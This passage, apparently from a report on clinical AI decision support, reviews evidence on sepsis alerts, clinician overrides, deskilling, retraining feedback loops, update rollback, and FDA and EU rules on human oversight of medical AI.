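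The best-known early system was a sepsis prediction model from Epic, the electronic health records company, and ran at hundreds of US hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. It generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of flagged patients had the condition.

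Many of those patients were already receiving treatment. The software identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. If a physician needs five minutes to check each alert, as in the earlier time budget, she would spend more than three hours finding one such patient. A physician who ignored most of these alerts may have been using her time sensibly.

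Epic and the researchers disagreed over what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model's measured accuracy also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that validations of the model produced an area under the curve (AUC) from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

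According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, in November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital trains on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than Wong and colleagues' 0.63. But it still produced a great many alerts, most of them false.

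As in the earlier example of 1,000 screening scans, even good software produces mostly false alarms when the condition is uncommon. The hospital can reduce them by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more cases of sepsis.

### Alerts that clinicians answer, dismiss or never open

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after receiving too many that are false or unimportant. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. An override is a recorded decision to reject an alert, so an unacknowledged alert doesn't count as one. The physician may already have been treating the patient or may never have seen the alert.

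Clinicians answered far more alerts from TREWS, a sepsis-alert system developed at Johns Hopkins with nurses and intensive-care doctors. At the request of these nurses and doctors, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it sent an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts during 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated, which implies an override rate of about 62%.

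These clinicians didn't accept alerts automatically, but they evaluated only 53 of every 100 within an hour. They evaluated another 20 within three hours and 16 later than that, and left 11 without an evaluation. A careful decision after four hours may be too late for a patient who is deteriorating quickly. However, a physician could have started treatment at once and filled in the form later.

A study of children in Qatar also found that clinicians acted on few alerts. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026), 659 patients had a sepsis alert at admission. Doctors managed 107 patients as having sepsis because of both an alert and their own suspicion, at most 16% of the 659.

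These override rates show that clinicians used their authority to disagree, but not how well they used it. If only 12% of alerts are correct, a physician who dismisses every alert without reading it has a 100% override rate and is right 88% of the time. To assess her decisions, the hospital would have to review the patients whose alerts she dismissed and count how many had sepsis that she had not already recognised. It would need the same check before using her overrides as training data.

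When AI and human staff disagree, the human may be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which both extracted hospital quality measures from records. The human had made the error in nearly half of their disagreements.

### Time to antibiotics

A sepsis alert can save lives only if clinicians do something sooner or better because of it. Delay in treating real sepsis is usually harder to reverse than an unneeded first dose of antibiotics, so the time to the first dose is a sensible early measure. Results vary widely:

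| Study | Comparison | Time to antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins hospitals: TREWS | Prompt response to an alert or not; not randomised | 1.85 hours shorter with a prompt response |
| Emergency department alert with a message to a pharmacist | Randomised | Median 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
| Hospital in Thailand | Randomised by cluster | Median 46 minutes instead of 50 |
| Scott and colleagues, septic shock alert | Sites activated in random order | No material difference |
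| Korean hospitals, cardiac arrest alert | Staggered introduction | 2.6 hours shorter in patients with sepsis; not statistically significant |

*The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, the source of the TREWS figure, attributes the saving to the system itself. But clinicians chose which alerts to answer promptly, and the patients they treated soonest may have differed from the rest. The same problem affects the mortality result from Adams and colleagues. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that they found in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. A well-staffed ward might both answer alerts faster and give better care in other ways. Every patient had an alert, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without the software.

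The randomised results are more modest. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes both the Thai trial and the trial in which a pharmacist also received a message. In the pharmacist trial, the median time to antibiotics fell by about 40 minutes, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (a median of 24.1, compared with 22.5). Involving a second person who could speed up the antibiotics may have helped as much as the prediction did. The Thai hospital had less room to improve because it already gave half of its patients antibiotics within 50 minutes, but the share treated within an hour still rose from 60.1% to 68.4%.

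Scott and colleagues' alert made almost no difference to early treatment, which 39.0% of patients received in one group and 38.9% in the other. The Korean study *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) did not measure whether clinicians acknowledged the alerts. The apparent saving of 2.6 hours therefore can't be attributed to their response, even if it wasn't due to chance.

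Older evidence looks more favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. This is an association and may not be due to the alerts alone, because hospitals that introduce them may also train staff and change treatment protocols. Few studies of machine-learning alerts measure clinical outcomes in real use. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), only three of 11 studies did so.

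### Colonoscopy after AI exposure

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues in which this AI assistance raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma (the adenoma detection rate) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

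Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors used to AI assistance perform without it. They used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before AI came into routine use (795 procedures) and the three months after (648). The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

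This could be deskilling, but Sánchez calls it only an early signal. The study had no control group, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. For example, if doctors tended to use AI on patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have fewer. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

Sánchez adds that the cause might be behavioural or organisational instead of a loss of ability. A doctor used to waiting for marks on the screen may look less actively when there are none, although she could still recognise an adenoma if she searched as before. A reminder or a few practice sessions might then restore her performance. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to periods with and without AI and measuring how quickly their unaided detection recovered.

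Even if the whole fall were due to AI, AI could still benefit patients overall. Suppose AI adds 14.4 percentage points to a doctor's original detection rate, as in Repici and colleagues' trial, and her unaided rate drops by 6.0 points. She would find adenomas in more patients than before if she used AI in at least 30% of her colonoscopies. With the 8.8-point gain from another trial that Sánchez describes, she would need to use it in about 41%.

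This calculation is less reassuring for human-in-command, in which the physician is supposed to be free to refuse the software. When she refuses it, her patient gets only her unaided performance, which may now be worse than before the hospital bought the software. If she knows this, she has a good reason to refuse less often, and she then gets even less practice. Deskilling also weakens verification, because a reviewer needs her own skill to find what the software missed. But a reviewer still has the software's output in front of her, while a physician in command must be able to work without it.

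No comparable evidence exists for the decisions that Olawade and colleagues assign to this role. Finding an adenoma is mainly a visual task, while deciding how to treat a patient in intensive care involves many kinds of knowledge. Sánchez searched for other studies that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had worked with AI and found none. Hospitals could collect such data by recording results from the cases that Ong and colleagues recommend handling without AI.

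### Emergency departments more widely

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies published between January 2015 and February 2025. Of the 20 that could be assessed for real-world evaluation, eight tested a system in live or prospective use and only two examined one after its introduction. None involved a generative language model. The pulmonary embolism study's five-year record is therefore unusual, and nobody can tell from this literature whether clinicians elsewhere also reject fewer AI findings over time.

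The review gives another example of alerts that rarely changed decisions. One hospital's software warned doctors when an imaging order seemed inappropriate. Each alert took them an average of 24 seconds, and the alerts led them to change only 0.1% of all imaging orders. Most orders may not have triggered an alert, so the share of alerts that doctors followed could be higher.

Faster action doesn't guarantee a better outcome. An alarm for heart attacks cut the time between a patient's arrival and the reopening of the blocked artery from 69 to 61 minutes, but major heart problems over the next year did not fall significantly. A study of another system, which helped doctors decide which COVID-19 patients to admit, reported lower mortality. Saleem and colleagues still consider the evidence too limited to conclude that such tools consistently improve outcomes, and they did not formally assess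 the studies' risk of bias.

Software can also become less accurate after hospitals start using it. A tool that predicted hospital admission from triage notes fell from 83% accuracy to 74% in real use. The AUCs of the COVID-19 system's two predictions fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and from 0.89 to 0.80. Only three of 20 studies described any provision for updating the model.

Such a decline would be especially risky where clinicians' level of trust had become fixed. Suppose 12 of every 100 embolism flags are false and radiologists reject those 12. If false flags later rise to 20 per 100 and radiologists still reject only 12, they accept at least eight false findings, while the override rate in the hospital's log stays at 12%.

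## Tests of systems that learn from clinicians' decisions

Developers can retrain software on newer cases when it becomes less accurate. The active learning role rests on the assumption that clinicians' decisions are good data for this retraining. Olawade and colleagues give two main examples: literature screening, in which software learns from researchers' choices of articles, and home monitoring, in which clinicians' responses refine the alerts.

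A researcher's decision about an article doesn't change the article, but a nurse's response to an alert can change what happens to the patient, and the developer may later use that outcome as a label. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a review, makes a related distinction by timing. Developers mostly use active learning in the technical sense before a hospital adopts a model, to choose which cases experts should label. Retraining on clinicians' corrections happens after the hospital starts using the model.

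### Choosing which cases an expert labels

The technical method saves expert time by skipping cases that would teach the model little. It usually runs as a loop:

1. The developer trains a model on a small set of labelled cases.
2. The model predicts a diagnosis for every unlabelled case, and the developer's program scores how uncertain each prediction is.
3. An expert labels the most uncertain cases.
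4. The developer adds these labels to the training set and retrains the model.
5. The loop stops when accuracy on a separate test set is good enough or no longer improves, or when the money for labelling runs out.

A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives a scan a probability p of showing cancer, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For three scans, the calculation gives:

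| Predicted probability of cancer | Entropy (bits) | Order if the most uncertain goes first | Order if the likeliest cancer goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | First | Third |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | Second | Second |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | Third | First |

A radiologist with time for only one scan would label the first. But entropy measures only the model's uncertainty, so this method may never send a radiologist a scan that the model gets confidently wrong, as it would the third scan if that scan actually shows a scar. A developer can guard against such mistakes by adding some randomly chosen cases to each batch.

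The predicted probability for some scans stays near 0.5 because the image is blurred, and labelling more of those scans may not help. Each uncertain case may also need several opinions. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* describes a study by Brandenburg and colleagues that used active learning to select video frames from robot-assisted operations on the oesophagus. At least three medical experts annotated each selected frame. At three opinions per frame, leaving out 500 uninformative frames would save 1,500 annotations. The review also notes that an earlier survey of active learning in medical imaging covered mostly prototypes with little clinical use.

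### Savings in literature screening

The figures for literature screening are more precise. A team writing a systematic review may have to check thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few studies that belong in it. Olawade and colleagues report that *An evaluation of DistillerSR's machine learning-based prioritization tool for title/abstract screening* (Hamel, Kelly and colleagues, 2020) found a median reduction of 47.1% in this work.

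Hamel and colleagues replayed 10 finished reviews with 69,663 records in total. The software used the reviewers' recorded decisions on a small batch to rank the remaining records by how likely they were to be relevant, then took the next batch from the top of the ranking. This is the method in the last column of the table above, as opposed to choosing the most uncertain records first. The team counted how many records the software went through before finding 95% of those the reviewers had selected for full reading.

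The 47.1% is the share of records that reviewers still had to screen. The paper's abstract reports it as the reduction in workload, but the results section gives it as the share screened. The figures for the 10 reviews, which range from 27.5% to 70.0% with a median of 47.1%, confirm this. The median reduction was therefore about 53%, so Olawade and colleagues slightly understate it. *Artificial Intelligence Resources for the Screening of Titles and Abstracts*, a scoping review, lists the proportion needed to screen and the reduction in workload as separate measures.

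Other studies report "work saved over sampling". A team that read 95% of the records in random order would expect to find 95% of the relevant ones, so this measure subtracts the 5% of work the team would have saved without the system.

| Simulation | Work saved over sampling, at 95% of relevant records found |
|---|---|
| Hamel and colleagues, 10 reviews (calculated) | 25% to 68%, median 48% |
| Three orthopaedic reviews | 50% to 72% |
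| Reviews of treatments | 61% to 90% |
| Reviews of prognosis | 32% to 60% |

The orthopaedic figures come from *Machine Learning assisted systematic reviewing in orthopaedics*, and the last two rows from *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies*. In the second paper, the treatment reviews had a smaller share of relevant records among those screened than the prognosis reviews did. This fits what Hamel and colleagues observed, that the software usually saves more work when fewer records are relevant. The articles given to the software at the start can also affect the savings. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* describes a study in which the workload fell sixfold, and up to tenfold when a researcher first gave the software two relevant articles.

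Finding the last few relevant records is much harder. To find all of them, Hamel and colleagues' software had to go through a median of 96.6% of the records. In their simulations, stopping at 95% of the relevant records missed none that were included in the finished reviews. But a team doing a new review can't know when it has reached 95%. Hamel and colleagues warn that an estimated 95% could be 91%, and suggest screening a few more batches before changing the procedure.

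Their estimate of time saved, a median of 29.8 hours per review, is also more conservative than it may sound, because it assumes that the software replaces only one of two reviewers for the remaining records. A person still checks every title. A clinic that let software hide the 5% of cancers it found hardest to identify would not have this protection.

In these simulations, reviewers had made their decisions before the software ranked anything, so it couldn't have influenced their labels. The labels still contained the reviewers' own mistakes. Hamel and colleagues cite a study that found an error rate of 10.8% in human screening decisions.

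### When an alert changes its own label

A deployed system can affect the labels it later learns from. In the earlier example of 100 flagged patients, the hospital's records show 20 deteriorations instead of 40 because nurses acted on the alerts. Suppose the software had correctly predicted a 40% risk for each of these patients and sends an alert at 30% or more.

If the developer retrains the model on that year's records alone, the model will predict a 20% risk for such patients and stop sending alerts. The next year, 40 of them will deteriorate. Retraining the model again will raise the prediction back to 40%, and the alerts will resume. Patients will benefit from the software only every other year, even though each update fits the latest data correctly.

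Liley, Emerson and colleagues describe the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021). When an existing score prompts clinicians to intervene, it affects their patients' outcomes. A new score fitted to those outcomes gives wrong probabilities once it replaces the old one. Recording which patients received treatment helps, but the developer must then estimate what would have happened to them without treatment. A hospital could measure this directly by withholding alerts from a random group of patients, but that would be hard to justify if it believed the alerts saved lives.

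Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of the effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the interventions worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% in specificity after one retraining. Clinicians' effective use of a model can therefore cause its retrained version to produce many more false alarms.

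### How accepted errors become labels

Automation bias can also produce wrong labels. Suppose software wrongly marks a certain kind of lung scar as cancer, and a hospital sees 100 such scars a year. The developer retrains the model each year on the radiologist's labels. For this kind of scar, the new model predicts a probability of cancer equal to the share she labelled as cancer. The software marks anything at 50% or above as cancer.

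| How the radiologist labels the 100 scars | Labelled as cancer | What the software does next year |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every mark and rejects 30% | 70 | Marks them again |
| Sees every mark and rejects 60% | 40 | Stops marking them |
| Sees no marks and is right 80% of the time | 20 | Stops marking them |
| Labels 20 without marks and 80 with them, at the same rates as in the first and third rows | 60 | Marks them again |

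In the first row, the software would appear in the hospital's records to be right about 70 of the 100 scars, although it was wrong about all of them. A developer who checked the software against these records would think it was working fairly well. The last row shows that a few independent labels can't correct the error if the developer just mixes them with the rest. The radiologist would have to label more than 40 of the 100 scars without seeing the marks, or the developer would have to give the independent labels more weight.

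Biopsy results could correct many of these labels if the hospital sent them to the developer. Labels that miss a cancer are harder to correct, because a patient whose scan appears clear doesn't usually have a biopsy. By the time anyone finds the cancer, the developer may have retrained the model with that scan labelled "clear".

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this kind of loop with about 31,000 intensive-care records. Their model predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. They started with data from the late 1990s, updated the model with each year's records and tested it on the next year's, up to 2019. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they recorded the patient as having died, as if doctors had ended active treatment because of the prediction.

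This is a deliberate worst case, because doctors wouldn't follow every prediction and not every patient would die if they did. Adam and colleagues also left out correct alerts that prevent the predicted outcome, which were the subject of Vaid and colleagues' simulation. Within these limits, they found that several choices by the developer affect how quickly a model deteriorates:

- **Alert threshold.** The threshold that looked best at the start wrongly flagged 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter one, which flagged 9%, gave better average performance after 2002.
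- **Model complexity.** When the model began by wrongly flagging 20% of survivors, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, because it could fit the false labels more closely. Standard techniques to limit overfitting helped considerably.
- **Old data.** In a separate test on income data, frequent updates did little extra harm if the developer kept the original training data. They did significantly more harm if each update discarded older records.

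Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of halving the number of false labels. Correcting half of the model's errors at random slowed the deterioration more than raising the threshold until the model made half as many errors. This suggests that even an imperfect reviewer can protect later versions of the model. But clinicians don't correct errors at random. The same symptoms often mislead both clinicians and the model, so the errors they miss are probably concentrated in the cases where the model most needs correcting.

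These problems are hard to detect before deployment. Hospitals often begin with a silent trial, in which clinicians can't see the software's predictions. The trial can measure the software's accuracy, but, as Adam and colleagues point out, hidden predictions can't change any labels. After deployment, the model may seem stable or even appear to improve when the developer tests it against labels it has influenced.

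Machine-learning research outside medicine has found a similar pattern. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied image and text models whose outputs became part of later training data, and found that retraining can make a model more useful while also amplifying its biases. For models that meet certain conditions, the paper shows that the total added bias is at most δ × (m + k)/m, where δ is the most bias that one round of training can add, and each round's new data contain m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model. This limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples, and 10δ if they label one in ten. A hospital's records would count a diagnosis that a clinician approved without much thought as a human label, but it may be partly the model's.

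Direct evidence from hospitals is still scarce. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* searched for research published between 2020 and July 2025 on clinicians correcting or adapting AI systems already in use. Only 15 studies met its criteria, out of 3,466 records. The review proposes using corrections without retraining. Clinicians would adjust the model's inputs, outputs or selected settings while the validated model stayed the same. A mistaken correction to one patient's output would then affect only that patient. The proposal is conceptual, though, and a fixed model can't learn from valid corrections.

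### What the clinician has to record

If developers retrain software on clinicians' decisions, some of the labels must come from judgements made without seeing its output. Adam and colleagues recommend randomly selecting a fraction of patients and recording the clinician's opinion on each one before and immediately after the prediction appears. The first opinion provides an independent label, and any change shows how much the prediction influenced the clinician. The developer can then leave out cases where the predictions seem unreliable.

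The selection has to be random because a clinician who chose the cases herself might choose easy ones or skip the sample on busy days. The extra work depends on her role. A radiologist who reads every scan anyway only has to enter her finding before the software's marks appear. A physician who relies on a sepsis score to decide which patients to examine would have to examine some extra patients for the sample.

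The software may also hide cases from the nurse. Suppose a home-monitoring service sends 100 alerts a week, of which 40 are real. After retraining, it suppresses 50 of them, including 10 real ones. Of the 50 that still reach her, 30 are real, so the share of correct alerts rises from 40% to 60%. Olawade and colleagues count a rise in this share as an improvement, but the service now misses a quarter of the real problems. It gets no feedback on them because she never sees those alerts. To provide that feedback, she would also have to review a random sample of suppressed alerts.

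The clinician also needs to record why she dismisses an alert. Suppose that of 100 dismissed alerts, 50 are false, 30 are correct but already dealt with, and 20 are unchecked. Treating them all as false alarms would mislabel at least 30. If she recorded her reasons, the developer could label the first 50 as false and the next 30 as correct, and leave out the last 20. Choosing from a menu of three options plus "uncertain" would take much less time than justifying each override in writing.

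Developers should keep those reasons linked to any changes they make because of them. *FeedbackLogs* (2023), a general proposal for machine-learning projects, describes records that link people's feedback to each update and show where in the development process the change occurred and how the developer measured its effect. It acknowledges that some feedback, especially subjective comments, is hard to turn into an update. If hospital software had such records, a developer who found that nurses had misunderstood the "false alarm" option could trace which versions had learned from their responses.

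### Updates that improve accuracy but harm care

An update can make a model more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases the old version got right. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, call this predictive churn and warn that it undermines users' trust. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, describes research showing that a more accurate update can reduce the combined accuracy of the person and the model.

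Clinicians' experience with the old version helps to explain this. Suppose the old software makes 10 errors in every 100 cases, all of a kind that a radiologist has learned to look for. She catches 80% of them, so two get through. The new software makes eight errors, but six are of an unfamiliar kind. She catches 20% of those six and still catches 80% of the other two, so about five errors get through. She might catch more as she learns the new version's weaknesses, but each update could make some of that knowledge out of date.

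A hospital should therefore test the previous and current versions of a model on the same set of past cases with reliable diagnoses, and check which cases' results changed as well as the total number of errors. It should also tell clinicians about any new kinds of error. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg propose keeping the previous model alongside the current one and combining their predictions. This could reduce sudden changes, but it would not remove an error that both models had learned from the same false labels.

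### Rolling back a bad update

A faulty update can reach every patient at once, but unlike most clinical errors, it is easy to undo. If the developer has kept the earlier version, the hospital can restore it, perhaps within hours. The harm to patients may be much harder to undo, and it grows until somebody notices the fault.

Suppose a screening programme reads 5,000 mammograms a week, including 50 with cancer. An update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so it misses five more cancers a week. If radiologists catch 39% of those, as readers did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, about three more women a week receive a false all-clear, which adds up to about 12 after four weeks and about 160 after a year.

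Restoring the old version prevents further errors of this kind but doesn't help the women who have already received a letter. The programme can identify whose mammograms to reread only if it recorded which version processed each one. In the review model, the recoverable share of the loss depends on those records and on how quickly the programme detects the problem.

A small sample of independent readings wouldn't quickly reveal that the new version misses more cancers. If radiologists read 5% of the mammograms without AI, they would see about 10 women with cancer in four weeks. The old software would have marked nine of them and the new version eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a stored set of 500 past cancers, the two versions would mark about 450 and 400, so a test before release would be much more informative. The programme would still need the independent readings,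 because patients and equipment change after the stored cases are collected.

Rollback also has to include the training data. If radiologists accepted the faulty version's errors for three months, those errors remain in the hospital's records as labels after the hospital restores the old model. The next retraining could bring the fault back unless the developer removes or corrects those labels. If the fault built up over several updates, the previous version may be no better than the current one, so the developer needs to keep older versions too.

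### Predetermined change control plans

Olawade and colleagues argue that regulation generally assumes a model will stay the same after deployment. They ask when a change to an adaptive system should require a new regulatory submission. In the United States, predetermined change control plans are a partial answer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires manufacturers to submit significant changes to a medical device for review before marketing the changed device. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through these plans, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

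Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and introduce the update;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a separate review. For example, a plan for lung-nodule software might allow retraining on new scans so that the software marks fewer scars as nodules, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above a stated minimum. The plan would not let the manufacturer extend the software to diagnosing pneumonia.

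This arrangement suits periodic updates better than a model that changes after every decision, because the manufacturer has to show that each new version meets the agreed standard. The arrangement's value depends on how the protocol defines a correct label. If the test set contains diagnoses that radiologists made with the software's marks on the screen, a model could pass by repeating its own mistakes. A strong protocol would therefore require labels that were either made by people who had not seen the software's output or confirmed by biopsy or follow-up. It would also state how far performance can fall before the previous version is restored.

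## Laws and regulators' rules on the clinician's role

A change control plan regulates the software, while other rules cover how clinicians use it. These rules are good evidence of what lawmakers and regulators expect, but not of what works, because a legislature can require oversight before anyone has measured whether it protects patients. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes compliance checks ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. A hospital could pass a checklist even if its reviewers caught only a fifth of the software's errors.

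### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI-enabled medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, meaning those in class IIa or above under EU device law. The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer, usually the hospital.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

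- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The power to leave the system out of a particular decision is close to what Olawade and colleagues mean by human-in-command. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so having a human on the loop could comply. It has a stricter rule, which doesn't apply to cancer diagnosis, for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

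The AI Act requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias. This may not achieve much, since even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse with flawed advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. For example, a manufacturer can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist has to read in a morning.

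Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It doesn't mention whether anyone could undo the harm from a wrong decision. Reversing an output may not undo the harm, since a doctor can cancel a wrong prescription after the patient has taken the tablets.

Article 7 of the Act lists reversibility among the factors the Commission must consider before adding new uses to the list of high-risk purposes. However, it treats every adverse effect on health as hard to reverse, so it doesn't distinguish a needless recall from a missed cancer.

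### Dates for medical devices

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline for medical device manufacturers to comply with Article 14 from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the high-risk purposes listed in the Act itself, which include the triage of emergency patients, the deadline is now 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay gives businesses more time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished.

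If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private clinic could therefore buy a system in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

The Omnibus also softened a general training duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it.

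Even the 2028 date may not hold for medical devices. MedTech Europe, an industry body, says the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council insisted on keeping both sets of rules in parallel. The Commission has separately proposed revising device law to end this arrangement. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, AI-enabled devices would then not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission made specific ones apply.

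The Parliament's public health committee has backed removing duplicate requirements but wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. None of this is law yet. If the revision passes before August 2028, hospitals may never have to apply Article 14 itself to most of their AI devices.

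### A prostate MRI system under two laws

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) sets out what EU law would require of a hospital that used AI to triage MRI scans for prostate cancer. In the paper's case study, the software sorts the scans into three groups. No human reads the scans that it confidently classes as free of significant cancer, and its output becomes the final diagnosis for those scans. Less certain negatives and probable cancers go to a radiologist. The paper cites an estimate that this kind of triage reduces radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

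The system is high-risk under the AI Act and class III, the highest risk class, under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Both laws require monitoring after the product reaches the market. The requirements for human oversight come almost entirely from the AI Act. The MDR has only a general safety requirement that might imply the need for a way to override the software.

The MDR's classification rule takes account of reversibility by putting software in class III if a decision based on its output could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. The MDR doesn't define the overseer's duties, however. Article 14 does, but those duties don't depend on whether harm would be permanent.

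Shojaei and colleagues point out that "human oversight" could mean verifying each output or making sure that the whole system works properly. Reading every scan would defeat the purpose of the triage, so for the cleared scans they propose other safeguards:

- the software sends uncertain cases to a radiologist, and staff can do the same if an image is poor or the output looks wrong;
- radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans;
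- MRI operators check image quality, and urologists and pathologists report cancers that the software appears to have missed;
- the hospital keeps a log of outputs, software versions, overrides and the reasons for them.

If several cleared patients turn out to have significant cancer, the hospital should report a suspected serious incident. The manufacturer must then notify the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died. If the fault affects only one type of scanner, the hospital might stop automatic clearance for that type until the manufacturer corrects the fault.

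Rereading a random sample of the scans that the software clears helps measure its error rate, but it protects few patients. Suppose the software clears 125 of every 1,000 scans, 1% of the cleared scans show significant cancer, and radiologists reread 10% of the cleared scans. The sample would contain only one missed cancer for every 8,000 scans performed. Many hospitals would have to pool their results to notice a rise in the error rate within a reasonable time.

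Shojaei and colleagues also advise hospitals not to attempt local fixes during an incident investigation, to keep the evidence intact. But a hospital could preserve the logs and images and still send every new scan to a radiologist, which would be safer if the suspected fault might be causing permanent harm. The study is a legal analysis without clinical data, so it doesn't show how well any of these safeguards would work.

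### The regulators' risk matrix and the AMA's classes

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a risk framework for medical software in 2014. It assigns each product to one of four categories, from I (lowest) to IV (highest), based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the significance of the software's output:

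| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The matrix therefore puts software that only informs a decision in a lower category than software that makes the diagnosis, even for the same disease. It doesn't assign a role to the clinician, so a clinician might review a category IV product's output carefully or not at all.

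The framework considers reversibility only indirectly, in that its definition of a serious condition includes cases where timely treatment could limit irreversible consequences. But it assigns a category to each product based on the condition, so a recommendation to give antibiotics for suspected sepsis falls into the same category as one to withhold them. In the earlier sepsis example, reviewing the output before acting was harmful for one of these recommendations and worthwhile for the other.

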